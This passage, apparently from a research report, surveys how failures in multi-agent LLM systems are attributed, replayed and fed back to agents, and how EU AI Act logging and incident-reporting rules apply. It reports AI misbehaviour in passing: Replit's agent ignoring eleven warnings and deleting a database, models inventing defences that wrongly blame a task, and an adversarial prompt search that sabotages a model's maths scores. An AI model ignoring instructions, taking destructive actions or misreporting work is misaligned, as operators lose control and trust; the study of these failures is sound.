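Scores have risen since then, partly because of changes that have little to do with the model. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with complete logs and the software needed to rerun them. The table shows how different changes affected the share of steps that models identified correctly.

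| Change | Failures tested | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps and the annotators' guidance in the prompt | Hand-built system in Who&When | 6% | 24% | Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o | 15 from Who&When with clear labels | 44% | 53% | Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o | 14 from Who&When with doubtful labels | 24% | 7% | Ma and colleagues |
| Inputs and settings added to the log | 220 in TraceElephant | 17% | 30% | Chen and colleagues |
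| Replay added to the complete log | 220 in TraceElephant | 30% | 33% | Chen and colleagues |

Better logs helped a lot in finding the step that caused a failure. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed for this reason.

Replay added little by comparison. It found the right step in six more of the 220 failures, a difference that could easily be chance. However, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the method reran the system for only three steps after each change. That was often too few to show whether the change would have rescued the task.

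The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 covers only 15 cases, so the nine-point difference is between one and two cases, which is too few to show how much a stronger model helps. Both models are also old by now. Current models would probably do better on cases with sound labels, but they can't reliably match doubtful ones.

Specialised methods have also improved the scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on more than 2,000 labelled failures, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18%. Barke and colleagues' system writes checks based on the tools' descriptions, any rules the agent must follow, and the run so far. In one example, a shopping agent reported that 11 T-shirts were available, but a check counted them in the tool's response and found a different number. A language model then uses the failed checks to choose the critical step. The system improved accuracy at finding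 that step by an average of 75% over earlier work, equivalent to a rise from 20% to 35%, for example.

Early mistakes are especially hard to find. For Magentic-One, the hand-built system in both benchmarks, Chen and colleagues' method found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. One likely reason is that later steps inherit an early mistake and can look worse than the step that caused it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination" and uses the model's internal attention patterns to trace evidence of error back to earlier steps. However, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while reading, only weakly separate the steps that caused failures from the rest, so they trained another model to make the difference clearer.

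### Types of failure and disagreement between annotators

Knowing the kind of failure can be useful even without knowing the exact step. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. About 44% were problems with the system's design, such as agents repeating steps or not knowing when to stop. Another 32% arose between agents, for example when one didn't ask for information it needed. The remaining 24% were failures to check the work properly.

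Annotators agreed well on these types after refining the definitions together over several rounds, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their kappa was 0.79 on systems that weren't used to develop the list. But when *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced the list to four types, three annotators working independently reached only 0.62. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models also gave different reasons for the same failures, even with the same inputs and definitions.

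Even perfect agreement about which type of error occurred in a run wouldn't show that the error made the run fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Cemri and colleagues also found checking failures in many successful runs. The list of failure types can still suggest useful changes, since two design changes to these systems raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%.

People find it harder to agree on which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) asked three experts to review 289 runs and mark every step that had helped cause a failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, one expert expected the agents to start by searching the web, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code, and the two blamed different steps.

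In and colleagues conclude that scores on Who&When were low mainly because the benchmark allows only one right answer. They instead had models rank the suspicious steps, and scored rankings higher when they put the experts' most common choices at the top. On the hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13, where 1 is perfect. The models therefore notice many of the problems that experts notice. But nobody reran the systems with those steps corrected, so the experts and the models could both be wrong about which steps caused the failures.

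### Replaying a run of ten steps

Suppose an agent takes ten steps to find the cheapest hotel for a three-night stay and recommends the wrong one. An engineer suspects step 4, where the agent mistook the price of one night for the price of the whole stay. She corrects the total and replays the run from that point 20 times, and the agent recommends the right hotel in 14 of them. She then replays it another 20 times from the same point with the mistake left in, and the agent recommends the right hotel in three.

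The correction raised the success rate by 55 percentage points, though with so few replays the true effect could be from about 30 to 80 points. If the correction made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand such experiments.

She would have learned much less from a single replay, because even a useless correction would appear to work 15% of the time, and the right one would appear to fail 30% of the time. She also needed the uncorrected replays for comparison. If 13 of those had also succeeded, the agent would usually have recovered from the mistake, and the original failure would have been mostly bad luck in the later steps.

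The engineer might also worry that any interruption makes the agent more careful. She could test this by inserting a message of the same length that leaves the price wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list such placebos among the ways to alter the history an agent sees.

Automatic labelling can be less reliable. To label failures for training their model, Zhang and colleagues had another model propose a correction for each step in order, and chose the first step whose corrected rerun succeeded. Suppose they did this with the hotel search, and that correcting steps 1 to 3 had no effect, leaving each rerun with a 15% chance of success. The chance that at least one of those three reruns would succeed by luck is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. If correcting step 4 gave a 70% chance of success, the procedure would correctly name step 4 only about 43% of the time (0.85³ × 0.7).

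The true figure might be lower still, because a rerun from step 1 also gives the agent another chance to read the price correctly at step 4. An early step can then get credit for an improvement at a later one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes an open-source tool with a rule for handling this problem.

Ma and colleagues rerun the agent three times with each correction and count a diagnosis as validated if at least two reruns succeed. At the success rates in the hotel example, the right correction would pass this test 78% of the time and a useless one 6% of the time. But Ma and colleagues report no reruns without the correction, so we don't know how often their agents would have succeeded anyway.

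Even so, their test rejected many plausible diagnoses. For one set of Who&When tasks, they tested 99 diagnoses that a model had made from logs. The reruns validated 16, partly validated five and refuted 21; the other 57 were inconclusive. In one refuted case, the model had blamed a web-browsing agent for not finding a file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again didn't help.

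Another approach is to create failures whose cause is known. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly, injects one error, and keeps the run if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failures without annotators having to guess which step caused them. However, injected errors may differ from the mistakes agents make on their own, and each of these failures starts from a single error by design.

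### What a replay has to restore

Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the original Who&When logs because the logs contained only the agents' messages. They had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at every step, which included the text the model had received and the browsing history. They found that adding checkpoints to an existing system takes considerable engineering work.

Even a careful checkpoint can omit something needed to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each state with a fixed set of rules in place of a language model. The five copies of each state always matched one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

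The five copies differed from the original run because the checkpoint didn't save the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. All five started from the same wrong position, so engineers who check only that their replays agree with each other could miss the problem. Once the researchers saved and restored the position, every copy matched the original. The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, and nobody has measured whether they would matter with a language model making the decisions.

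Exact replay may be impossible when another company runs the model, because the model's outputs can vary even with the same settings. Engineers can instead compare success rates over many replays, as in the hotel example.

Engineers also need to restore the agent's environment. If an agent deleted a database at step 4, editing the log to show that it didn't would not bring the database back. That replay would test how the agent reacts to a false record. To test the effect of the deletion, engineers have to restart the agent from a point before step 4, with the database intact.

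### Is there a single decisive step?

Researchers define the step they are looking for in different ways. Suppose one agent invents a date at step 2, a checking agent approves it at step 5, and the final answer is wrong. Under Who&When's definition, the step is 2, because correcting the date there would have been enough to make the run succeed. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, which would be step 5, because the run could still have recovered if the checking agent had rejected the date.

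Both answers are useful, because an engineer could try to stop the first agent from inventing dates or improve the checks, which might catch other mistakes too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents often keep their answer even after receiving a correction or new evidence, so the failure to recover may matter more than the original mistake. But Chen and colleagues' definition depends partly on which agent was supposed to catch the mistake, which brings it closer to assigning blame.

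"Inevitable" is also a demanding standard when outputs vary. In the hotel example, correcting the mistake at step 4 made a large difference, but the mistake had not made failure inevitable, since the agent succeeded in three of 20 replays with it left in.

Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one Who&When case, they found that the labelled step didn't meet this standard, because the orchestrator recovered from that mistake by switching from a web-browsing agent to one that reads files. The run failed for good only later, when an agent invented a file path.

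Correcting any one of several steps may be enough to rescue a failed run. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When failures and thought the labels were uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, so correcting any one attempt might have been enough. In five, it was unclear whether to blame the orchestrator's instruction or the agent that carried it out. Seven had no clear error at the labelled step.

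The answer also depends on how strong a correction the engineer allows. Telling the agent the name of the cheapest hotel at step 1 would make almost any hotel search succeed, but it wouldn't show that step 1 was at fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for small corrections that don't reveal the solution. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) look for minimal edits that turn failure into success.

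Sometimes no single correction is enough. Suppose that in another hotel search the agent misreads a price at step 4 and a currency at step 7. It succeeds 15% of the time with both mistakes, 20% if the engineer corrects either one, and 75% if she corrects both. Correcting one step at a time would suggest that neither mistake matters much. *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values, which average each correction's effect over every possible order of corrections. Correcting step 4 adds 5 percentage points if it comes first and 55 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30 points, the same as step 7's. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the tool has so far been validated on only two artificial examples.

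The cause may also lie outside the agent's decisions. Barke and colleagues sorted 170 failures into nine causes. Four of the causes were incomplete requests, requests for which the agent had no tool, blocked access and system faults, and together they accounted for 45 failures. In a set of simulated shop conversations, incomplete requests caused 13 of 39 failures, although an agent could sometimes avoid this problem by asking a question.

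Ma and colleagues traced some of their inconclusive cases to missing tools. One web-browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article but could only scroll a page at a time, and it couldn't read PDF files. After the researchers fixed both problems, the agent could solve three tasks for which new instructions alone hadn't been enough.

### What a wrong attribution costs

Engineers who blame the wrong step may make a change that leaves the cause in place. If the engineer in the hotel example blamed step 10, where the agent chose the hotel, she might tell the agent to double-check its choice. It would then compare the same wrong totals and confirm its mistake. The change would slow every search and might add errors without removing any.

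Suppose a method finds the right step 30% of the time, roughly what Chen and colleagues achieved with complete logs. A team that built a fix for every diagnosis would aim about 70% of its fixes at the wrong step, though some of those might still help. The team could instead replay the run three times with each proposed correction and build a fix only if at least two replays succeeded. At the success rates in the hotel example, about 85% of the diagnoses that passed this test would be right, but the test would also reject about a fifth of the correct diagnoses.

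Misjudging whether the agent or the task is at fault can also cause problems. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested models on failures from a software engineering benchmark, where a faulty task can make a good agent appear to fail. The best system, which could run code and tests, agreed with human judgements almost as closely as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.833 compared with 0.929). Weaker models too often blamed the task and invented plausible defences of the agent. A team that believed them might delete a good test and leave the fault it had exposed unfixed.

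Even a correct attribution shows only what would have made one run succeed. Supplying the right total at step 4 fixes this hotel search, but the agent could make the same mistake on another website. A more lasting fix might be a search tool that labels each price as per night or per stay. The engineer would need to test it on hotels and websites not involved in the original failure.

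## Giving an agent the explanation of its own failures

An engineer who knows why an agent failed can change its tools or tell the agent what went wrong. Researchers have tested the second option in experiments where an agent fails a task, receives an explanation, and then tries again or moves on to other tasks. The same agent can also retry without the explanation, so these experiments have a control group, which hospitals lack. They are the most direct test of whether explaining failures raises accuracy. Explanations mostly helped, but how much they helped depended heavily on what they contained and where their evidence came from.

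### What a diagnosis adds to a score

Suppose an automatic grader marks the hotel recommendation from the earlier example as wrong. That grade is one bit of information, either right or wrong. Someone who reads the log might instead identify the missing check by writing, "The agent never checked whether each price covered one night or the whole stay."

If there are 100 plausible changes to the agent's instructions and only one would fix the problem, an engineer with only scores to go on would try about 50 of them on average, testing each several times. With a correct diagnosis, she could try the right change first. Even a diagnosis that is right only 30% of the time, roughly what automated attribution achieved with complete logs, would cut the average to about 36 if she tried the suggested change first. The information that scores lack comes from the log and from what its reader knows about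 hotel prices, so a careless reading may add nothing.

Much of this work began with *Reflexion* (2023), in which a model turns a score into a short written lesson that the agent sees on its next attempt. Success rose by 22 percentage points on household tasks in ALFWorld (a text-based simulation), by 20 on HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), and by up to 11 on Python programming.

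*VRL-Bench* (2026) repeated two of these tests with a plain retry for comparison. On HotpotQA, agents that saw their lessons led by one or two points on the second to fourth attempts. By the fifth, they had solved 49% of the questions, while agents without lessons had gone from 36% to 50% by retrying alone. On ALFWorld, however, showing agents their lessons on about three-quarters of the later attempts raised average success across all attempts by 7.1 points, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13.

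Reflexion's lessons were for another attempt at the same task. Newer systems write lessons for tasks the agent hasn't seen, either by revising the agent's standing instructions or by building a library of advice.

### How GEPA revises instructions

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a system of the first kind. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, rewrites an AI system's prompts (its written instructions) and leaves the underlying model unchanged. The AI system may have several modules, each with its own prompt. GEPA works as follows:

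1. It divides the training examples into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a selection set, which it uses to compare versions. At first the only version is the original one.
2. It chooses a version to improve. It finds the top scorers on each selection example, drops any version that another one matches or beats throughout, and picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more examples.
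3. It runs that version on three feedback examples and records each module's inputs, outputs and reasoning.
4. A grading program gives each run a score and a written comment, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed.
5. A language model reads the current prompt, the records, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt for one module.
6. GEPA runs the new version on the same three examples. If the score has risen, it keeps the new version and scores it on the whole selection set.
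7. It returns to step 2 until it has used up its allotted runs, then outputs the version with the best average on the selection set.

Agrawal and colleagues improved several systems, including one that answers HotpotQA questions by searching twice. The original prompt for writing the second search query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version is about a page long. It explains that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, and tells the model to look for what is missing and avoid "merely paraphrasing the original question". In the prompt's example, the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". That advice probably came from a single failed run.

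In GEPA, the model that writes the new prompts is told to collect specialised facts about the task as well as strategies that worked. The resulting prompts therefore contain both explanations of failures and information about the task.

### GEPA compared with learning from scores

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that learns only from scores. GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 runs for each task. The table gives test scores out of 100.

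| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
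| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA raised the average by 9.6 points and GRPO by 3.7. GEPA's biggest gains were on the two search tasks, and it did clearly worse than GRPO on competition mathematics. This may be because a prompt can easily specify what to search for but can't so easily improve a model's algebra.

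The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. That prompt was only 1.7 points better than the original. Counting all the runs in the table, GEPA needed 3 to 13 times fewer runs than GRPO, which is still a large saving when each run is slow or expensive.

This comparison can't show how much of the gain came from explanation, because the two methods differ in several ways. GEPA changes prompts while GRPO changes weights, and GEPA also receives information that GRPO doesn't. On HotpotQA, for example, the grader's comments list the documents the system still needs to find.

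GEPA's gains also depend on how it chooses which version to revise. When Agrawal and colleagues had it always revise the best version so far, the average gain on four of the tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. Both methods used explanations of failures, so about half of the gain depended on how GEPA searched for improvements.

These results also complicate the action hierarchy, which ranks instructions as weak because people forget them. A prompt is part of the model's input on every run, so it doesn't fade as staff training does. But a model can still ignore it, as Replit's agent ignored eleven warnings.

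### Separating the diagnosis from the extra attempt

A better test of explanation starts from the same failure and varies what the agent learns about it. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as cutting stock with as little waste as possible. Each program had to use a prescribed method. Of the 972 first attempts, 119 failed. A plain retry fixed 67 of these failures, while a retry after the model had diagnosed its failure fixed 94. With up to ten attempts, the totals were 110 and 117, so the diagnosis mostly reduced the number of attempts needed.

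Specific feedback worked much better than vague feedback. The next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when another model had checked the code and named a defect in the method, but in 25 of 64 when the agent was told only that the result had missed its target. Some of this difference could be because a missed target is harder to fix than a defect in the method.

The most common defect in the method was claiming that a solution was the best possible without proving it. On one problem, Claude Sonnet 5 made this mistake in all ten attempts when it had no diagnosis, but corrected it on the second attempt when it was given one. The final answer was the same number in both cases, so a grader that checked only answers would have missed the failure.

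Claude Sonnet 5 made 92 of the 96 unproven claims. If Cheng and colleagues had accepted such claims, diagnosis would have led by 8 cases instead of 27 after one retry. The agents given a diagnosis also saw their previous code, while the plain retries started from scratch.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested those two ingredients separately on 378 short programming tasks, giving three small models up to eight retries each. The table shows the percentage of tasks they eventually solved, with model size in billions of parameters.

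| What the model saw when retrying | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Giving the models test results produced no measurable improvement over telling them only that their program was wrong. Seeing the failed program made the two smaller models do worse, which Verma attributes to anchoring. A model that saw its own program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh.

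Retrying with test results seems to help the smallest model only when compared with its first attempt. The model solved 56.6% of the tasks at its first attempt and 12 points more after retrying with test results, but that was 6 points less than with plain retries. This disadvantage was smaller for better models and had almost disappeared in the largest of the three. Current leading models are far more capable than any of these, which may be why diagnosis helped in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

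Other experiments suggest that the content of an explanation matters more than its form. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), agents played a text adventure and received feedback on their errors. Feedback that included the permitted alternatives raised success by 42 to 44 points over raw error messages, whether it was a structured record or ordinary prose. Without the alternatives, it worked little better than the raw messages. But listing the alternatives comes close to giving the answer, and someone investigating a real incident may have no such list.

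*SkillRevise* (2026) tested diagnosis in a system that revises an agent's written task guides. Removing the diagnosis step reduced successes from 53 to 28 out of 86.

A general list of common mistakes can sometimes give an agent most of the benefit of a diagnosis of its particular failure. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a model wrote the scoring rules for training another AI system. On the hardest tasks, a full diagnosis led to results 29 to 75 points better than a message that the results were "suboptimal". Both kinds of feedback included the same performance figures. But on one of those tasks, a fixed list of common mistakes produced most of the improvement without a diagnosis. Writing such a list requires knowing the common mistakes, so the list may depend on explanations of earlier failures.

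A written summary can also be worse than no explanation. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the code and prompts around a model. On a text classification task, it reached 41.0% accuracy when given only scores, 34.9% when also given written summaries, and 57.0% when given full records of the runs, probably because the summaries didn't show which step had failed.

### Lessons for new tasks

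Rescuing a failed task doesn't necessarily prevent the next failure, which will usually happen on another task. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent's lessons carry over to new tasks. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes short pieces of advice. For each new task, the system adds the most relevant advice to the agent's instructions. On a benchmark of web tasks, this raised the success rate by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

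Ouyang and colleagues also measured how much the failures contributed. On the benchmark's shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without any advice, 46.5% with advice drawn only from successes, and 49.7% with advice from failures too. Most of the improvement came from successes. The 3.2 points from failures amount to about six tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Adding failures to a rival system designed to store successful routines lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%.

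Models may not always need the explanation in words. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of wrong and right answers to mathematics problems. On average, the models did better when they saw only the answers side by side than when they also saw written explanations of the mistakes. Apparently, they could work out what had gone wrong from the answers alone. That is harder after an incident if nobody has a correct run to compare with the failed one.

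### Correcting one step and running again

Another way to test a diagnosis is to act on it at the step where it places the mistake. *AgentDebug*, a system by Zhu and colleagues, looks for the error that led to the others and gives the agent corrective feedback. It raised success by a relative 26% across three benchmarks, a gain that would take a 40% success rate to about 50%. *AgentDebugX*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, describes an open-source toolkit that detects a failure, attributes it to a cause, proposes a recovery and reruns the agent.

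In one test, Bonagiri and colleagues tried three times to repair the same 12 failed mathematics runs, and repaired six, seven and eight of them. These counts include any runs that would have succeeded on a plain retry.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies agents that handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. For each of 62 failures, a model reads the whole run and replaces one action, and the agent then continues by itself five times. To account for retries that would have succeeded anyway, the agent also continues five times from its original action, as a placebo. Replacements by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo did. The replacement action could not contain written advice, so the improvement must have come from changing what the agent did or found out.

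Canale and Soulis chose failures that a second try rarely fixed, so the gain would probably be smaller for failures that are partly due to bad luck. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model and may have needed more than one correction.

They also tested whether models could prevent failures while the agent was still working. A supervising model saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, just before the agent carried it out, and could replace one action per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. Mistakes are easier to find when the model knows that the run has failed.

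### Self-correction without outside evidence

In most of the successful experiments, the agent received outside feedback, such as a test result or another model's verdict on its code. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without such feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

A review can lower a model's accuracy because the model may also change right answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When it reviews its answers, it corrects 30% of the 20 wrong ones, gaining six, but spoils 10% of the 80 right ones, losing eight. Its score falls to 78.

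Models have improved greatly since 2023, but *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) found a similar weakness. Models translated problems into a formal language and then tried to repair their translations. In one condition, a model reviewed its own work, and an automatic check rejected unsuitable changes. In the other, an ordinary program diagnosed the errors. Self-review did worse in 16 of 20 comparisons, by 2.8 to 20.7 points, and better in only two. A model's own diagnosis can still be useful when based on outside evidence, as it was in GEPA.

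### From benchmarks to incidents

Most of these experiments depend on an automatic grader, but a company such as the online shop may have no answer key. ReasoningBank has a model judge each run instead, and in one test the judge was right 72.7% of the time. Simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results, so the method seems to tolerate some wrong verdicts. But even when the judge correctly recognises a failure, the lesson drawn from it can be wrong about the cause.

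GEPA's first check on a new prompt is also easy to pass by luck. If a system succeeds on half of its runs and a revision makes no difference, the revised version will do better on the three examples about 34% of the time. The larger selection set should catch most useless revisions. A team that writes a rule after every incident without testing it on a larger set could accumulate many useless rules.

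Even a correct lesson can do harm in the wrong situation. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) found that lessons about failures misfired when the failure wasn't present, and that removing them from an agent's growing set of instructions improved its performance. The system keeps the lessons in a separate store, shows one to the agent only when it detects a matching failure, and saves a new one only if the agent has recovered.

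Instructions can also fit the training examples too closely or interfere with one another. On IFBench, which tests kinds of instructions that weren't in the training set, a variant of GEPA that merged prompts from different versions scored 28.2, below the original prompt's 36.9. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merges, but overfitting may have contributed. They also used GEPA to search for harmful additions to a prompt. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to output the answer template without filling it in.

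Stored lessons can also create a privacy problem. For PUPA, GEPA generated a prompt about hiding private details from an outside model, and one version includes a person's name as an example of what to remove. Only the trusted model receives the prompt, but anyone who shared it would also share the name.

All these gains were measured on benchmarks, where failures are common, and incidents in ordinary use may be much rarer. A test of 300 refunds would probably not include the ten-order failure, so GEPA could not use it to improve the prompt, and a prompt that prevented it would score no better than one that didn't. Engineers could instead start from the case in an incident report, create several hundred variations with different customers and products, and test whether the new instruction prevents the wrong refund without causing errors in ordinary ones.

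## The EU's rules on keeping logs and reporting serious incidents

Engineers need to know what happened in a past incident to build a test from it, and usually only the company that ran the system has the records. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some companies to keep such records and report serious incidents to the authorities. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and power most agents. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report and investigate serious incidents, but in practice not before December 2027. Makers of the most capable models already have to report them, but the requirement to explain what went wrong comes from a voluntary code.

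### Logs of high-risk systems

An AI system counts as high-risk if companies or governments use it for certain sensitive decisions, such as hiring, lending or policing, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks, identify substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use.

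Explaining a particular failure isn't one of the Act's stated purposes for logging, and for most systems the Act doesn't list what a log must contain. *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, interprets the duty broadly. It suggests logging each output with information about how the system produced it, partly to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Such a log could be very useful to an investigator, but a company might decide that times and error codes are enough. The technical standards meant to help companies comply are late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

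The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to any match, and who checked the result. If the system mistakes a passer-by for a suspect, an investigator can find the image and the person who approved the match. But the minimum log won't contain the image of a suspect the system failed to recognise, because it includes only inputs that led to a match.

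A detailed record of the software can miss what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't show. For example, when Waymo's remote assistant wrongly answered "No" about the school bus, a log of that answer would not have shown how clearly the assistant could see the lights.

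Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 19*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change this period. Discrimination can take longer than six months to notice. If an agent rejects a job applicant in January and she complains in August, the company may already have lawfully deleted the log.

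### Reporting and investigating a serious incident

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have widely criticised the vague terms in this definition.

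The table compares the first-report deadlines for high-risk systems with those in the code of practice for general-purpose models. Each deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident or, under the code, from when it learns of its model's involvement.

| What happened | High-risk systems | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
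| Widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting rule for high-risk systems, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*, applies as soon as the provider finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company can therefore report that its agent caused a loss without knowing why, and can send an incomplete report first.

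The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But Article 73 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, doesn't list what the complete report must contain, and doesn't require the provider to check whether the same failure happens again. The authority that receives the report has seven days to take "appropriate measures", which is too short to verify most explanations.

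Article 73 also protects the evidence. If an investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later attempts to find the cause, the provider has to inform the authorities first, though it doesn't need their permission.

Suppose an agent ranks job applicants with employment gaps near the bottom, which discriminates against women who took maternity leave. The provider's engineers could save a copy of the agent, remove the gaps from some applications and have the copy rank them again. Because this leaves the original intact, they could presumably do it without telling anyone. If they retrained the only version they had, nobody could repeat the test on the agent that produced the original rankings. If the agent relies on another company's model, that model may change without the provider's involvement, so saving the agent's own code is not always enough.

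The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft eight weeks after that deadline, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for focusing on single agents and single events. According to the article, the draft assumes that each incident has a simple cause, although some of the most serious risks come from interactions between AI systems.

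### Which agents the high-risk rules cover

Most of the agents described so far would fall outside these rules. An online shop's refund agent isn't high-risk, and neither is a general coding agent like Replit's, but an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. A program that predicts deaths from pneumonia could also be high-risk if a company sells it as a medical device, but the company would report most harm under medical device law and use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. Driverless cars mostly come under separate vehicle laws.

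The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties and the rules that define high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The regulation didn't postpone Article 73, which covers reporting serious incidents and applies from 2 August 2026, according to the annotated edition of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 73*). But until the definitions apply, it's hard to tell which systems a company would have to report on.

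For high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. A company could still be selling the same hiring agent in 2029 without keeping the required logs, though few agents are likely to go that long without a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

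### What makers of the most capable models must report

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The maker of such a model must track and document serious incidents and report "relevant information" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If Replit's agent used such a model, the deletion could have fallen under Article 55, but it isn't clear that deleting a database counts as serious harm to property.

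Article 55 doesn't mention causes. The details of what companies must report are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. A company's first report under the code has to describe the chain of events that led to the incident, the harm, the model involved and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

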